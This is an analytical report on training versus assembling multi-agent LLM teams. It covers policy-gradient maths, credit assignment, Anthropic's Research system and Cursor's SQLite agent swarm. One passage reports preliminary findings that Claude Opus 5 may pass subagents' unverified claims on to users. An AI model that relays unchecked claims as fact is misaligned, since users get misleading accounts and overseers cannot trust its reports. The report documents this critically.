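# Whether frontier AI agent teams will be trained jointly or assembled from separately trained models

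## What it means to train a team jointly or to assemble it

AI developers now sell systems in which several large language models, or several copies of one model, work on a single task. One copy might plan a piece of research, five others might search the web, and the first might then write up what they found. A developer can assemble such a team by connecting finished models with written instructions and ordinary software, or train it jointly by updating the models according to whether the team's work succeeds or fails.

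Joint training optimises the performance of the group, whereas the models in an assembled team were each trained to perform well on their own. The two kinds of team can be hard to tell apart from outside, but the difference affects how well the agents work together and what a developer can promise about the group's behaviour. In mixed cases, only some of the agents learn from the team's results.

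### Agents, orchestrators and the harness

The industry uses the word "agent" loosely, but Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", which is precise enough for questions about training. A model by itself answers one prompt and stops. To act in the world, it needs software that calls it, runs any web search or shell command in its output, and calls it again with the result, until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit.

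That software is the harness. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, reports the common shorthand that an agent is a model plus a harness. The glossary separates the "scaffolding" (the system prompt, the tool descriptions, and the rules for what the model remembers) from the harness, but notes that "harness" covers both in products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The broad sense is enough here because neither the scaffolding nor the rest of the harness has weights to train.

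In most teams one agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Anthropic calls it the lead agent. The agents that work on the parts are subagents. Each has its own context, meaning the text available to it, and returns a result to the orchestrator, but not necessarily the steps that led to it. In a team, the harness has to carry messages between agents as well as run tools, and it usually limits how many subagents can exist at once.

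The same model can behave differently in two harnesses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, formalizes this with a model that sees only the prompt the harness makes from the situation and can choose only among the actions the harness offers. Training ordinarily changes the model and leaves that interface fixed, whereas the builder of an assembled team rewrites the interface around fixed models.

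### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, together written as θ. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the weights. A complete attempt recorded for training is called a rollout, and its score is the reward, R. For a coding task, the reward might be the share of tests that pass. The model's policy, π, is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible actions in each situation.

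The aim is to raise J(θ) = E[R], the reward that the model earns on average. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that this average rises fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · ∇ log π_θ(a) ]

Here a stands for the actions in a rollout, and ∇ log π_θ(a) is the change of weights that would make those actions more likely. The trainer multiplies that change by the reward and averages over many rollouts. Actions from high-scoring rollouts get a stronger push than actions from low-scoring ones, so the policy gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The trainer needs only a score at the end of each rollout, not the right answer at each step or a mathematical model of the web or the compiler.

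In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from R, such as the average score of other attempts at the same task, and call the difference the advantage. The update then makes actions from attempts that score below the baseline less likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action being evaluated. A well-chosen baseline also makes the estimate of that direction less noisy.

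### Whose weights the team's outcome updates

Now let the team have n agents with weights θ₁ to θₙ, and let R score the team's finished work. The objective becomes

J(θ₁, …, θₙ) = E[R]

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, write essentially this objective for agents that take turns, each with its own parameters. Its partial derivative ∂J/∂θᵢ measures how the team's expected score changes when agent i's weights shift a little and everyone else's stay put. The formula for it is the same policy gradient as before, with agent i's actions and the whole team's reward. (Fixing n is a simplification. An orchestrator that can create subagents partly decides n for itself.)

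The ways of building a team then differ in which of these derivatives anybody computes.

| Arrangement | Weights that the team's outcome updates | Derivatives computed |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled team | Nobody's | None of the ∂J/∂θᵢ |
| Orchestrator-only training | The orchestrator's (θ₁) | ∂J/∂θ₁, with θ₂ to θₙ held constant |
| Joint training, shared weights | One set θ that every agent uses | The sum ∂J/∂θ₁ + … + ∂J/∂θₙ, taken where all the θᵢ equal θ |
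| Joint training, separate models | Each model's own | Every ∂J/∂θᵢ, each applied to its own model |

The members of an assembled team may have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, including practice at using tools over long tasks, but their weights are not updated using the team's score. Instead, engineers optimise the team by hand, watching it work and rewriting its instructions. Anthropic names prompt engineering as its main way of improving coordination.

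Orchestrator-only training falls between joint training and assembly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 while keeping its subagents frozen, with their weights unchanged. According to *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), the aim was to avoid unstable training and ambiguity about which agent deserved credit for a result. The same paper lists a related approach, AggLM, which trains the model that merges candidate answers and, in the main experiments, freezes the model that generates them.

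The fullest recent example of shared weights is a 120-billion-parameter model from the company General Reasoning. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) organises it as a small firm in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, and they all coordinate through a message board and shared files. All nine run on one set of weights, so a "data engineer" differs from a "quantitative analyst" only in the text in its context. Every token that any agent generates gets the same advantage, computed from the organisation's total reward, and no agent stays frozen. Messages carry a training signal only for the agent that wrote them, because they do not count as the recipient's actions. Besides the outcome, the reward includes small penalties for botched tool calls, and one for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allows, to force the model to practise working in a group.

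Training separate models together requires more infrastructure. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes a system in which each model has its own pool of processors for generating rollouts and its own process for updating weights. All the models take part in the same rollouts, and a router then sends each agent's experience to the model that produced it. M-GRPO also trains separate models together, one for the leader and another for the subagents.

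Whether a team's agents share weights is a separate question from whether those weights were trained on the team's results. Ten copies of a model trained only on solo tasks are still an assembled team, even with a message board added. In the Avalon experiments, Zarov and colleagues put two other developers' finished models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same organisation harness, so that copies of each model had to run the firm. Each model scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it did working alone in that harness. Avalon's own model, with the eight-specialist budget, gained on 12 of the 16, and by 3.6 percentage points on average across all of them. The three models also differ in the rest of their training, and Avalon's had long practice with these tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training. But the agents shared weights in all three teams, so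 weight sharing cannot explain the difference.

Zhang divides the field differently, into training with frozen subagents, joint training with a shared baseline, and "decoupled" training in which each role gets its own advantage. That division is sensible for choosing an algorithm, but it puts MATPO, a single model that plays two roles, in the same class as M-GRPO, which uses separate models. Whether the roles share weights is a better guide to what a team's outcome can change, because an update to MATPO's planner also changes its worker, while an update to M-GRPO's leader leaves the subagents' model unchanged.

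### A searcher and a writer

An invented example shows how different the results of these arrangements can be. A team has two agents, a searcher and a writer. The searcher looks things up and sends the writer either short or full notes. The writer either trusts the notes or rechecks them, then turns them into an answer.

Suppose a developer trains each agent alone. The searcher's solo test favours concise notes, so short notes score 0.9 and full ones 0.7. The writer's solo test supplies good notes prepared in advance, so rechecking them is mostly wasted effort. Trusting the notes scores 0.8 and rechecking them scores 0.6. Neither test measures the team's probability of success.

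| | Writer trusts | Writer rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| **Searcher sends short notes** | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| **Searcher sends full notes** | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Short notes leave out qualifications, so a writer that trusts them makes errors. Rechecking fixes some of these errors. Full notes leave little to fix, and rechecking then does slightly more harm than good.

Separate training produces a searcher that sends short notes and a writer that uses them without rechecking, because each does best that way on its own test. Together they succeed with probability 0.50, the lowest of the four combinations. If the searcher is then frozen and the writer is trained on the team's outcome, the writer switches to rechecking, which raises the team's success probability to 0.65. Rechecking only compensates for the short notes, and further training of the writer alone can't improve the result. The best joint policy,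 in which the searcher sends full notes and the writer uses them without rechecking, succeeds with probability 0.80.

Freezing an agent does not always make the team worse, though. If the developer had frozen the trusting writer and trained the searcher instead, the searcher would have chosen between 0.50 and 0.80, and the team would have reached the best cell straight away. The result of training one agent and freezing the rest therefore depends on whether the developer trains the agent whose habits most need to change.

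To see what gradient-based training does here, let p be the probability that the searcher sends full notes and q the probability that the writer trusts what it gets. These two numbers play the part of θ₁ and θ₂. Weighting each cell by its probability gives

J(p, q) = 0.50(1−p)q + 0.65(1−p)(1−q) + 0.80pq + 0.75p(1−q)

which simplifies to

J(p, q) = 0.65 + 0.10p − 0.15q + 0.20pq

and the two partial derivatives are

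∂J/∂p = 0.1 + 0.2q

∂J/∂q = 0.2p − 0.15

The first is positive for every q, so the searcher should send full notes more often whatever the writer does. The second changes sign at p = 0.75, so the writer does better to recheck the notes if the searcher sends full ones less than three quarters of the time, and to trust them if it sends full ones more often than that. We therefore can't say whether the writer should trust the notes until the searcher's policy is fixed.

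### Why agents that learn together face a moving target

Suppose both agents now learn at once, starting from where separate training left them, with p near 0 and q near 1. p has to start slightly above 0, because a searcher that never sent full notes would never produce a rollout in which they raised the reward. The derivative is about +0.3 for the searcher and about −0.15 for the writer, so the searcher starts sending full notes more often while the writer starts rechecking more. If both probabilities follow their derivatives in small steps, q falls to roughly 0.8 by the time p passes 0.75. Then the writer's derivative turns positive and q rises again. The team ends with the searcher sending full notes and the writer trusting them, for a reward of 0.80.

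The writer spent the first part of its training learning something it later had to unlearn. The lesson was correct for the searcher at the time, but the searcher then changed while the task stayed the same. This is called the moving-target problem. Each agent in a jointly trained team has the other learners as part of its environment, so its environment changes whenever they are updated. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment stays fixed. A compiler used to score a model's code, for example, applies the same rules throughout training.

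In this table the detour does no lasting damage. Large training runs are less tidy, partly because the data can go stale. Long rollouts take hours, and developers do not like to leave processors idle while the slowest one finishes. In the training run that Zarov and colleagues describe, a set of rollouts could begin under one version of the model and end under a later one, with no limit on how far apart the versions were. An agent can then be learning from work with teammates that have since been updated. Performance still improved over the run, so training can evidently tolerate this problem at that scale.

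The order of training can matter too. Suppose full notes with a rechecking writer succeeded 0.60 of the time instead of 0.75. A developer who first trained the writer against the frozen searcher would again arrive at short notes and rechecking, with a success rate of 0.65. Both derivatives would be negative there, so slightly more frequent full notes or slightly more trust would lower the success rate. Switching to joint training at that point would leave the team where it is, even though another combination in the table reaches 0.80, because the gradient depends only on the effect of small changes to the team's current behavior.

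All of this comes from the term 0.20pq, the part of J in which the two agents' choices multiply. Su and Wu make the corresponding distinction between independent subtasks, where the reward for each agent's part depends only on that part, and dependent subtasks, where it also depends on what earlier agents produced. Without the product term, each agent's derivative is a constant, so the target stops moving. The separately trained team would still do badly, because the best team under J = 0.65 + 0.10p − 0.15q sends full notes and rechecks them, and the solo tests reward the opposite of both. Separate training can therefore fail in two ways. The solo tests may measure the wrong thing, which better tests would fix. Or the right behaviour may depend on the partner, in which case a solo test is right only if it contains a good stand-in for that partner.

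Some developers combine individual and team scores. *Stronger-MAS* gives each agent its own local reward plus the team's reward multiplied by a weight α. In the original example, with a trusting writer, full notes raise the team's score by 0.3 and lower the searcher's solo test score by 0.2. With α = 1, switching to full notes changes the searcher's reward by +0.1, so it still switches. With α = 0.5, the change is −0.05, so it stays with short notes. Both cases count as joint training because the team's reward is used to update every agent's weights, even though only the first improves the team's score.

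### Credit assignment

A single team score also doesn't show how much each agent, or each action, contributed to the reward. Working this out is called credit assignment. In the example, the separately trained pair scores 0.50. If only the searcher changes its habit, the team gains 0.30. If only the writer does, it gains 0.15. If both do, it gains 0.25, which is less than the gain from the searcher's change alone. No fixed pair of numbers for the two agents' contributions adds up correctly in every case. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove that, in general, fixed per-agent credit exists only if the agents do not interact; when they do, each agent's contribution depends on which others are present.

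Even so, the simplest training rule, which gives every agent the whole team's reward, can still work. The same paper shows that shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, exactly along ∂J/∂θᵢ, but adds noise. If the writer trusts its notes when the searcher happens to have sent full ones, the team probably succeeds and the writer is pushed towards trusting, whether or not trust was a good policy overall. These accidents cancel over enough rollouts and leave 0.2p − 0.15, but over only a few they can outweigh it.

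Rewarding only the agent whose work the team used creates a worse problem than the one it is meant to fix, because it trains agents to get picked even when they add nothing. Ben-Gal and Tong give the example of two agents that answer the same question and a router that uses the first one's answer 80 per cent of the time. When both answers are correct, the first agent adds nothing, since removing it would still leave a correct answer. Yet it receives an average reward of 0.8. A better fix is to keep the team's reward and subtract a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output. This preserves the average direction of the training updates and can reduce their noise. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments with small models on school-level maths problems, one such signal learned faster than shared reward in a team of nine and tolerated twice the learning rate. In a team of three, training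 showed no difference between the signals. This fits the idea that the noise grows with the number of other agents, but two team sizes on one easy benchmark are weak evidence for a trend.

A related complaint is free-riding, where an agent contributes little but still collects the team's reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) holds that training on a common team signal leaves this largely unresolved. Zhang adds that the signal for any one decision gets weaker as the record of the team's work gets longer, though the survey deliberately gives no rate. Both worries seem right in practice, but they concern the strength of the signal. On average, shared reward does not favor idling when useful work would have raised the team's score. It corrects idling slowly, however, and a limited budget of rollouts may run out before it does.

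Assigning credit for the orchestrator's decisions is also hard. If the orchestrator creates a subagent and the team succeeds, the rollout contains no evidence of whether the team would have succeeded without it, because that branch never ran. Zhang treats this as a basic obstacle. Many attempts at the same task partly supply the missing comparison, provided that the orchestrator creates the subagent in some of them and not in others. Once the orchestrator has settled into always or never creating subagents, more attempts no longer help.

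How much credit assignment matters depends partly on how many rollouts a developer can run. Zarov and colleagues did not try to estimate any agent's contribution, but they used large batches, starting at 200 groups of 16 attempts per training step and growing to as many as 900 groups. Over 200 steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks, across four team sizes including the single agent, rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. Moonshot froze its subagents partly because credit was ambiguous, and this run is fairly direct evidence that the ambiguity need not prevent joint training, at least for nine agents that share their weights. Moonshot's swarm can have up to a hundred subagents, and at that size chance variation in the other agents' performance could add much more noise to each agent's training signal.

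## Teams assembled from finished models: Claude Research and Cursor's coding agents

A developer that never trains on the team's outcome has no gradient to divide among the agents, but it still has to find out which agent went wrong. In June 2025, Anthropic described how it did this for the Research feature of its Claude assistant. In July 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a more elaborate method for coding agents.

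### One query through Claude Research

In Anthropic's example, a user asks which companies are building AI agents. The lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the harness truncates any context that grows past 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lead agent then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each part of the search.

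Each subagent searches in its own context window. After every result, it checks what is still missing and adjusts its next query. It may read many pages and return only a list of companies, which keeps the pages out of the lead agent's context. The lead agent combines the lists and decides whether to stop, change its strategy or create more subagents. When it stops, a separate citation agent searches the documents for the source of each claim in the report before the report goes to the user.

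In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before continuing. It couldn't redirect a subagent that had misread its task, the subagents couldn't talk to each other, and one slow search could delay the whole system. Anthropic accepted these limits because they kept coordination simple. Teamwork therefore depended mostly on how well the lead agent wrote instructions and merged the results.

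### How much of the gain is coordination

Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4 working alone with a team in which Opus 4 led Claude Sonnet 4 subagents. On an internal research evaluation, the team's score was 90.2 per cent higher, or about 1.9 times that of Opus 4 alone, but Anthropic did not publish either score. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as it does for the model Anthropic uses to grade research reports, Opus 4 alone can't have scored above about 0.53. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by splitting the work among subagents, while the lone agent searched for them one after another and failed.

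The team probably also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many, so on average a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic does not report giving the single Opus 4 agent an equal token budget.

Anthropic's analysis of another test suggests that this matters a lot. OpenAI's BrowseComp tests whether browsing agents can locate hard-to-find information. Token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance on it, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 per cent. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. The 80 per cent describes how scores and token use varied together on BrowseComp, not how much of the 90.2 per cent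 gain on the internal evaluation came from computation. We can't infer from it how the Research team would have scored on that evaluation with a single agent's budget.

The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle. An agent with one limited context may have no good way to use fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, and dividing the work among agents makes this possible. A fair comparison would give the single agent a large token budget and a way to use it.

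Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 comes closer to that comparison. It includes BrowseComp runs in which a lone agent had a budget of 10 million tokens and could go beyond its context window by compacting earlier material. The teams were five or ten copies of Opus 5 that could message each other, each limited to 1 million tokens. The ten-agent team answered 93.6 per cent of the questions correctly, 3.1 points more than the best lone agent. The gap was similar for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic reported 86.57 per cent with several agents and 83.73 per cent with one.

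The three-point gain removed about a third of the lone agent's errors, though it is small next to 90.2 per cent. The gain in speed was much larger, with the ten-agent team 5.9 times as fast as the lone agent with the 10-million-token budget, by a measure that Anthropic calculates from token counts and tool time. Cost rose with the number of agents, so resources were not equal even in this comparison. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation, a five-agent team reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time that one agent needed, again by using more tokens.

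The models and tests differ from those of 2025, so these results don't establish what produced the original 90.2 per cent. I think much of the early advantage probably came from computation that a single agent could not yet use well, and that speed is the larger remaining benefit.

### Correcting the team by rewriting its instructions

Anthropic's first agent teams coordinated badly. The lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query, and agents distracted each other with constant updates. When the lead gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers found these faults by running the system's exact prompts and tools in a simulation and watching the agents work step by step.

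To stop subagents from duplicating searches, Anthropic had the lead agent give each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. To stop the lead agent from creating too many subagents, Anthropic put numbers in its prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Human testers noticed that the agents preferred content farms to academic papers, so Anthropic added instructions about source quality, which helped.

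Other faults came from bad tool descriptions, which can send an agent to the wrong tool. To fix them, Anthropic built an agent that tries a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrites its description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time.

This hand-tuning partly replaces gradient updates, and early on it needs few test queries. Anthropic reports that one change to a prompt might raise the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent, an effect large enough to show up in about 20 queries. The Avalon training run, by comparison, used 3,200 attempts for each of its first updates. But 20 queries are too few to detect an improvement of two percentage points, so hand-tuning gets harder as the remaining faults get smaller. Small changes to the lead agent can also unpredictably alter what the subagents do.

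The harness has changed since then as well. heise online's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Teams* describes an experimental feature of Claude Code in which agents are independent sessions that message each other directly and take work from a shared task list. In one of the harnesses Anthropic tested with Opus 5, the lead agent no longer waits for its subagents and can give them new instructions when they finish. Both changes address limits Anthropic named in 2025, and neither requires training.

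### What Anthropic discloses about training for delegation

Anthropic owns the weights of every agent in Research, so it could train them together. But in its published descriptions of how it trained Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic does not mention training them to delegate or work with other agents. The Opus 5 system card describes pretraining on a mix of data, then post-training to make the model an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic (2026) describes the training of the three later models in nearly the same words in its Transparency Hub summaries.

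That silence is weak evidence, because the descriptions are a few sentences long, name hardly any skills, and would probably omit training for delegation even if it had taken place. Delegation also seems to have improved. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 delegates better to subagents, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that early testers said the same of its successor. Anthropic also describes Haiku 5.5 as built for subagent work, among other uses. Joint training could produce such gains, but so could solo training with a tool for creating subagents, or a better general ability to write instructions. Prompts still matter too, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* offers developers prompting and harness patterns for multi-agent tasks.

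Preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them, according to a review by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. Before publishing Opus 5's system card, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare the draft alignment section with internal records. Mythos 5 also wrote that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said that it plans to analyse multi-agent settings in future. Passing on unverified claims is a more serious problem when the subagents are less reliable.

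### Cursor's SQLite experiment

In 2025 Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for multi-agent systems, because fewer parts of it can be done in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Cursor's early attempts support this view. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* describes a first design in which agents of equal status claimed tasks by locking them in a shared file. The agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, so twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks.

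Cursor then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. In January 2026 it had hundreds of agents write a web browser from scratch. Cursor says they worked for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) reported that the project ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and judged such systems buggy, expensive and not ready for business use.

*Agent swarms and the new model economics*, by Wilson Lin of Cursor, describes the company's next test. Cursor gave a redesigned swarm the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database engine, and told it to build all of SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents had no internet access and no copy of SQLite, its source code or its tests. Cursor graded the result on sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know the suite existed, and staff later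 checked the code for cheating and shortcuts.

Planners are what this report has called orchestrators, except that a planner can hand part of its job to another planner. Workers are subagents. Cursor formally graded four mixes of models and ran two more to get a sense of their cost. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists all the costs from Cursor's chart.

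| Planner | Worker | Cost | Final test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | $1,339 | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | $2,234 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | Informal grading only |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | Informal grading only |

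After four hours, the formally graded mixes had passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the suite. Cursor also ran the same models for the same time in its old harness, where they scored between 11 and 77 per cent. This is the most informative comparison in the experiment because the weights were identical, so better coordination software alone accounts for the higher score of every mix.

Most of the difference in total cost between the GPT-5.5 run and the Opus and Composer run comes from the number of tokens used, which a buyer looking only at price lists would not have predicted. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion. Dividing each run's total cost by its tokens gives about 72 cents per million for the first and 52 cents for the second. The Decoder, however, attributes the gap in worker costs, $9,373 for GPT-5.5 and $411 for Composer, almost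 entirely to price.

All of this is a company's report on its own product. Lin describes one run of each mix in each harness, so chance may account for some of the differences between mixes. The code Cursor published for outsiders to inspect comes from the run with Opus 4.8 alone, which is not one of the four runs it formally graded. The test suite checks whether answers are right, but not how fast the database is or whether data survives a crash. Cursor withheld SQLite's source code during the runs, but the code is public and the models had very likely seen it in pretraining.

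### The software that did the coordinating

In the old harness, the Grok 4.5 agents made 68,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) in under two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new run. Most of that work was wasted. The agents ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same code in incompatible ways, and Cursor stopped the run early. The new run had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours.

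Some conflicts arise because planners lack information about each other. Two planners may build the same component in different places, and the old Grok run ended up with three separate SQL packages. Lin reports that Cursor fixed this by prompting planners to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the work settle the same question. Planners that have information about each other can still make conflicting decisions and keep undoing each other's changes, so Cursor introduced shared design documents. Agents record decisions in these documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to it. If two documents contradict each other, a reconciler merges them, and the references carry the result to the code that depends on it.

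Cursor also wrote its own version control system, the software that stores and combines changes. With Git, the usual choice, agents wait for each other too often when hundreds of them work at once. The replacement can peak at about 1,000 commits per second, but the new Grok run made only about a thousand in its first two hours, so the extra speed hardly mattered. The control it gives Cursor was probably more useful here, since every change passes through the system and Cursor can detect collisions and act on them. For example, if a worker flags a file as bloated, the system blocks new commits to it until an outside agent has split it into smaller modules.

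When two workers make conflicting changes, a neutral agent resolves the conflict. Cursor had removed a similar role from the browser project because it created bottlenecks, and had left workers to settle conflicts themselves. By July, Lin was describing workers as bad at this because they tend to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. This reversal is typical of how assembled teams develop. Nobody worked out the right division of labour in advance, and what worked in one harness did not work in the next.

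Some of the swarm's problems came from habits learned in training. The models had learned not to touch core code, even when it needed to change, from working in existing codebases with people watching. Cursor could not retrain another company's model, so it changed the rules. An agent may now break core code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that depends on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that meets one of these errors reads the comment and updates its own part.

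Agents also keep a shared folder of notes, the Field Guide, whose index the harness inserts into every new agent's context. Lin reasons that because the models' weights are frozen, anything surprising that one agent learns is lost unless it writes it down. He suggests that later research could train models to write for their successors, with higher rewards for better notes. This would reward one agent for its effect on others, a step towards joint training.

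### Why a buyer cannot train a closed model

Cursor could not take that step with every team in the table. Training a model requires computing a gradient from its weights and changing them. A customer of a closed model can do neither, because it can only exchange text with the provider's servers. Cursor can record every rollout and score the finished database, so it has the reward and the data to train a team that includes Opus 4.8, but it doesn't have access to the model's weights.

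When Opus 4.8 is the planner and Composer 2.5 runs the workers, Cursor could therefore train only the workers and would have to leave the planner frozen. Moonshot did the reverse with Kimi, training the orchestrator while the workers stayed frozen. Composer is Cursor's own model, and The Decoder cites Cursor founder Michael Truell as saying it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic could in principle train the planner for Cursor, but it would have to process rollouts full of another company's output and maintain a separate version of Opus for one customer.

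A closed model can also change without the buyer's consent. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, so a worker that had learned to suit one planner would sometimes receive instructions from another. The buyer mainly controls the harness, and the provider can restrict that too. For newer accounts, Anthropic prevents customers from editing Claude's earlier context, to make it harder to copy the model's abilities.

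The barrier is lower for Cursor than it was. SpaceX recently bought the company, and Lin refers to Grok 4.5 as "our" model. The all-Grok team passed the whole test suite and cost $589 more than the cheapest mix. If the new owner allowed it, Cursor could train both roles of an all-Grok team on the team's results.

### What swapping models is worth

Giving up joint training lets Cursor choose the best available model for each role and replace it when a better one appears. For the browser, it found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Composer as the worker also cut the bill from $5,153 to $1,339, although Cursor draws no conclusions about the quality of the all-Opus run.

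Mixing models also helps with checking work. Cursor tried reviewers that ran on differently trained models and found that no single kind of review caught every problem, but dissimilar reviews caught more together. Copies of one model are more likely to miss the same problems, and joint training with shared weights would keep all the reviewers alike.

Swapping models can require changing the prompts, however, because prompts written for one model may not suit the next. Cursor wanted to include OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol in the experiment, but that model reacted more strongly than the others to literal and emphasised wording and went into runaway spirals. Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts, so it went back to GPT-5.5.

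A stronger planner can make the whole team more expensive. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but its plans were so short that its part of the bill was slightly smaller than Opus's. The Composer workers under Fable then used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, and the whole run cost $895 more. Fable's shorter plans may have left more for the workers to figure out. If so, training a planner to reduce the team's total cost, rather than just its own, would encourage longer plans.

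## Parallel reasoning products: many attempts by one model

The agent teams at Anthropic and Cursor divide a task into parts. Google, xAI and OpenAI also sell modes in which a model makes several attempts at the same question in parallel, then gives a single answer. Because the task isn't divided, most of the coordination is in turning the attempts into one answer. A developer can handle this step with software and prompts, or train the model to do it.

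### Voting, selecting and reading each other's work

In the simpler design, the harness gives the model the same question several times, and the model answers independently each time. The reasoning differs between attempts because the model picks its words partly at random. The harness then either takes the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency, or passes all the answers to a selector, often another model, which chooses one.

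Suppose a model makes five independent attempts, each right with probability 0.6, and a majority vote needs three right answers. The vote succeeds with probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.683

and the probability that at least one attempt is right is

1 − (0.4)⁵ = 0.990

The gap of 30.7 percentage points consists of the cases in which one or two attempts are right but lose the vote. A perfect selector would pick the right answer in all of them, so a better selector could recover at most 30.7 points. Voting succeeds more often if the wrong answers are scattered. If no two wrong attempts agree, two matching right answers are enough to win, and the vote succeeds at least 91.3 per cent of the time. But voting only works for answers that can match. Two correct proofs will rarely be identical, so proofs need a selector.

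The calculation also assumes that the model has the same chance of answering each question correctly. But a model has the same gaps in knowledge on every attempt and often misreads a question in the same way, so when one attempt is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. The table shows the effect on three models that each get 60 per cent of single attempts right.

| Chance that an attempt is right | One attempt | Majority of five | At least one of five |
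|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 60.0% | 68.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.3 on the rest | 60.0% | 57.7% | 91.6% |
| 1 on six questions in ten, 0 on the rest | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

In the second row, voting lowers the model's accuracy. It helps a little on the easy questions, but on the hard ones it usually discards the occasional right answer. In the third row, the errors are perfectly correlated, so four more attempts add nothing.

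In the other design, the agents read one another's attempts before the system answers. Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* quotes Elon Musk describing xAI's Grok 4 Heavy this way at its launch. He said the agents work independently and then compare their work, and that often only one has found the trick, which it shares with the rest. This could save correct answers that would lose a vote, if the other agents can recognise a good solution. Combining attempts can even succeed when every attempt failed, for example by joining the sound first half of one proof to the sound second half of another, which no selector could do. But agents can also adopt one another's persuasive mistakes.

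### Google's Deep Think

Google's Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models, seems to follow the second design. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. Jack Rae of Google DeepMind, quoted in TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025), described "parallel chains of thought that can integrate with each other". ETCentric's *Google Intros Deep Think Reasoning Model for AI Ultra Subs* repeats TechCrunch's description of the system as "multi-agent", a term Google's post does not use.

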